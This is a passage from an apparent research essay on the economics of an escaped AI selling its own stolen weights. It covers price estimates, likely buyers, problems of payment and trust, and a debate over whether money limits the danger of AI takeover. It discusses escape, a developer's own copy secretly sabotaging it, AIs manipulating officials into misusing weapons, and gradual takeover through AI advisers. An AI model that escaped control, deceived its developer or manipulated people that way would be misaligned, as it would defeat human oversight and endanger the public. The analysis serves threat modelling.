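| Value of a monopoly on Alice | $1 trillion | $3 trillion |
| Total profit after Beta enters | $500 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Beta's share, and so the most it would pay | $50 billion | $750 billion |

The essay gives a range of $50 billion to $1.5 trillion. The upper figure is 50% of $3 trillion, which seems to leave out the halving, so $750 billion fits the stated assumptions better.

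Beta's share is hard to predict. Customers may stay with Alpha out of habit or because they distrust a pirated model, and Alpha can sue. But Beta might operate in a country that can't legally buy Alpha's models, or it might own robots and chip factories that make Alice more useful.

### A second seller

Another commenter, Ben Pace, objected that a second seller can cut profits by much more than half, because the two can undercut each other until the price reaches the cost of production. Xu agreed in theory, but was unsure what happens in practice and had found no data in a brief search.

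The price is very sensitive to this. The table changes only the share of the monopoly profit that survives competition.

| Profit that survives | What the weights are worth to Beta |
|---|---|
| 50% | $50 billion to $750 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion to $150 billion |
| 1% | $1 billion to $15 billion |

Today's AI companies have not undercut each other that far. Anthropic kept most of its revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, despite competing with OpenAI and Google. But those companies sell different models, while Alpha and Beta would be selling the same one. A chip shortage would help keep the price up, since a seller whose chips are all busy gains nothing by cutting its price.

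Alice could also sell to a third company, and so could Beta. *Reselling Information* (2020) models this problem and finds that buyers won't pay a high price today for information they expect to get cheaply later, because neither the seller nor the first buyer can commit to keeping it scarce. The paper's partial solution is for buyers to pay before they receive the information, but few companies would pay an escaped AI in advance.

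Alpha itself might be the highest bidder. In the low estimate, its profits fall from $1 trillion to $450 billion when Beta enters, so it loses $550 billion while Beta gains only $50 billion. Alpha would pay a great deal to keep Alice's weights off the market if it could be sure that no other copies were for sale. But like a ransomware victim, it would have only the seller's promise.

### The same steps with 2026 figures

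An escaped copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro could not sell its weights, because anyone can download them. Only a closed model could sell its weights, and the buyer would mostly be paying for its lead over open-weight models, which is now a few months.

A model has to earn its profits within that short time. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate that OpenAI took in about $6 billion during the four months in 2025 when GPT-5 was its flagship, and spent about $4 billion on inference. The remaining $2 billion is less than the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months before the release. By that measure, GPT-5 was worth 0.4 times what it cost, while Xu and Shulman assume a model is worth one to three times its cost.

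GPT-5 may be an unlucky example, and Sevilla and colleagues point out that some of the research will also benefit later models. Anthropic's results in the first half of 2026 look much better. After paying for serving, partner fees and marketing, it had up to 1.9 times its research computing bill left over. Including researchers' salaries would lower that ratio. So the assumption isn't unreasonable for a company that is doing well, but far from guaranteed.

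With GPT-5's $2 billion and the other steps unchanged, the weights would be worth $100 million to $500 million to a buyer on release day. That may be too low, because GPT-5 already had competitors and the calculation halves the profit again. If the sale and setup took two months, half of the four-month lead would be gone and the range would fall to $50 million to $250 million.

Even $100 million would be a lot of money for a small population of agents. It would pay for about 46,000 copies of K3.1 Pro on rented chips for a year, or eight influence campaigns the size of Project Lakhta. But the highest price, $500 million, would cover less than half the cost of a final training run like GPT-6 Astra's.

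### Who would buy?

One legal comparison is Apple's plan to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, reported in Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025). But *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a report that the deal is a cloud-computing contract, not a licence. Apple also gets a version modified for its own servers and a more capable successor. A buyer of stolen weights would get none of this, and a company like Apple couldn't use them openly.

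A government is a more likely customer. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quick survey of motives for theft, Banerjee guesses that states might pay $100 million or more, but gives several reasons to doubt it. Open-weight models are nearly as good, the weights reveal little about how the developer trained the model, and a country short of chips couldn't run it as cheaply as the developer can. Developers can also train a model to respond to a secret phrase, which would let them identify a stolen copy if the buyer offered it to the public.

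Banerjee sees more value in a model that its developer hasn't released, especially one that greatly speeds up AI research. A state could use it in secret and perhaps catch up with the leading companies, though it would need many chips to benefit. Xu and Shulman's argument works best for this case in 2026, since leading companies do have stronger models than the ones they sell.

Distillation gives some potential buyers a cheaper option. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of extracting billions of tokens from American models for distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Distillation cost about $1.3 million in the earlier example, and a buyer who can get some of a model's capabilities for that price has less reason to pay $100 million for the model itself.

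### Payment and trust

Selling information is hard even for honest people. *Raziel* (2018), a paper on private smart contracts, quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 explanation that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free.

A model's weights are easier to demonstrate than most secrets, because Alice could answer a buyer's test questions without handing over any files. The buyer would then have to check that the files delivered contained the same model. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using AI agents inside tamper-resistant hardware for this kind of deal. The agents inspect the goods and settle the payment, and the seller's secret stays inside the hardware unless the deal goes through. This might solve the problem of exchange, but it wouldn't stop Alice from selling another copy later.

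Without such a system, a seller with valuable goods can still fail to find a buyer. In August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers offered hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. WGBH's *Shadow Brokers Claim to Have Hacked the NSA's Hackers* (2016) reports that the group asked for 1 million bitcoins, then worth more than half a billion dollars, to publish one batch, and that losing bidders in its auction would not get their money back. The group later cut its demand to 10,000 bitcoins and received about ten, or $7,800, according to Vice's *NSA Exploit Peddlers The Shadow Brokers Call It Quits*.

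The security expert Bruce Schneier had guessed that the encrypted file on offer was random nonsense. He admitted the mistake in *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools* (Schneier 2017), after the group gave away the key. Bidders had good reason not to pay, since even an expert couldn't tell that the file was real.

Hackers selling code stolen from the French AI company Mistral had a similar problem, because an anonymous seller's promise of exclusivity is worth very little. In May 2026, they offered about five gigabytes of the company's internal code, though not its models' weights, for $25,000 or less. They promised to sell to only one buyer and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought it within a week, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. In September, what looked a lot like the same code was on sale again, according to *Mistral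 denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026).

Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor, did better. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes his written contracts to sell eight hacking components to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. The broker paid for the components and then made periodic payments for support. Such continuing payments give both sides a reason to honour the deal. For example, the seller loses future income if the goods don't work.

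Even so, Williams received only $1.3 million of the $4 million before getting caught. The theft cost the employer $35 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*, so Williams received about 4% of what the employer lost. Alice would also find it harder to sell support, because a buyer who has the weights can ask its own copy of Alice for help.

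That copy might be unwelcome, too. The buyer would be installing a model that had already escaped from one owner and would have to bear the alignment tax that Alice avoided. The buyer would also have to worry that the copy was still working with the seller.

Alice also could not take a buyer to court. *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue, partly so that they have more to gain from trade than from conflict. But even if Alice had those rights, a court would be unlikely to enforce a contract for stolen weights.

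### Does money measure danger?

Donald Hobson, another commenter on Xu and Shulman's essay, rejected the debate's assumption so far that a richer AI is more dangerous. Hobson argued that comparing Alice's resources with Alpha's assumes that an agent can gain resources only by slow reinvestment and that a rich company can withstand sabotage by a poor opponent. Money and equipment that belong to Alpha on paper might already be serving Alice. In Hobson's most extreme example, an AI with no nuclear weapons persuades military commanders to use theirs as it wants, and the commanders think the idea was their own.

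Daniel Kokotajlo agreed, and added that Alpha's own copy of Alice might refuse to help or secretly undermine the company. If no amount of money could make that copy cooperate fully, Alpha's wealth would be of little use. Alpha would also have to obey the law, while the escaped copy would not, although Alpha could more easily call on the government for armed force.

For evidence, Kokotajlo turned to history. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, describes three small forces that beat far richer empires in the early 1500s:

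- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and conquered an empire of several million people in about two years.
- Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from enemies with more cannons.

Kokotajlo attributes their success to somewhat better technology and to experience of diplomacy and conquest. After readers stressed the role of disease, Kokotajlo limited the claim to times of chaos, but dropped that limit after reading three long history books. Afonso's victories did not depend on plague, though he captured ports rather than trying to conquer whole empires.

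Local allies seem to explain a lot of Cortés's success. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, so the two sides were roughly equal in size. Counting only what Cortés had when he landed would have missed how many people already wanted to overthrow the Aztecs. Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings more allies for the next fight.

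We can't infer from three successes how often small groups win. Kokotajlo guesses that perhaps six to twelve other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and died, though they had no empire to conquer. The comparison also fits Alice better than a population of K3.1 Pro copies. Alice is more capable than almost anything its opponents have, while governments and companies in 2026 can use the same open-weight model as the agents, or a better one.

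Even if Hobson and Kokotajlo are right, a budget still shows what agents can buy. Diplomatic skill doesn't make 100,000 chips cheaper to rent. A population of agents with $50 million a year can't pay for a frontier training run, so it would have to steal the computing or find a rich ally. Investigators can use this to decide which data centres and companies to watch. The time it takes to save up also matters, because agents that need millions of paying customers are easier to notice than agents that need one official's password.

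But a small budget doesn't cap the harm. The WannaCry attack did vastly more damage than it earned in ransoms. Someone who persuades an official to misuse a weapon or a data centre doesn't have to buy either. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a conflict between two groups of people, one with AI advisers who gradually become its real rulers. That group would supply the money and weapons, so the AIs would hardly need to earn anything.
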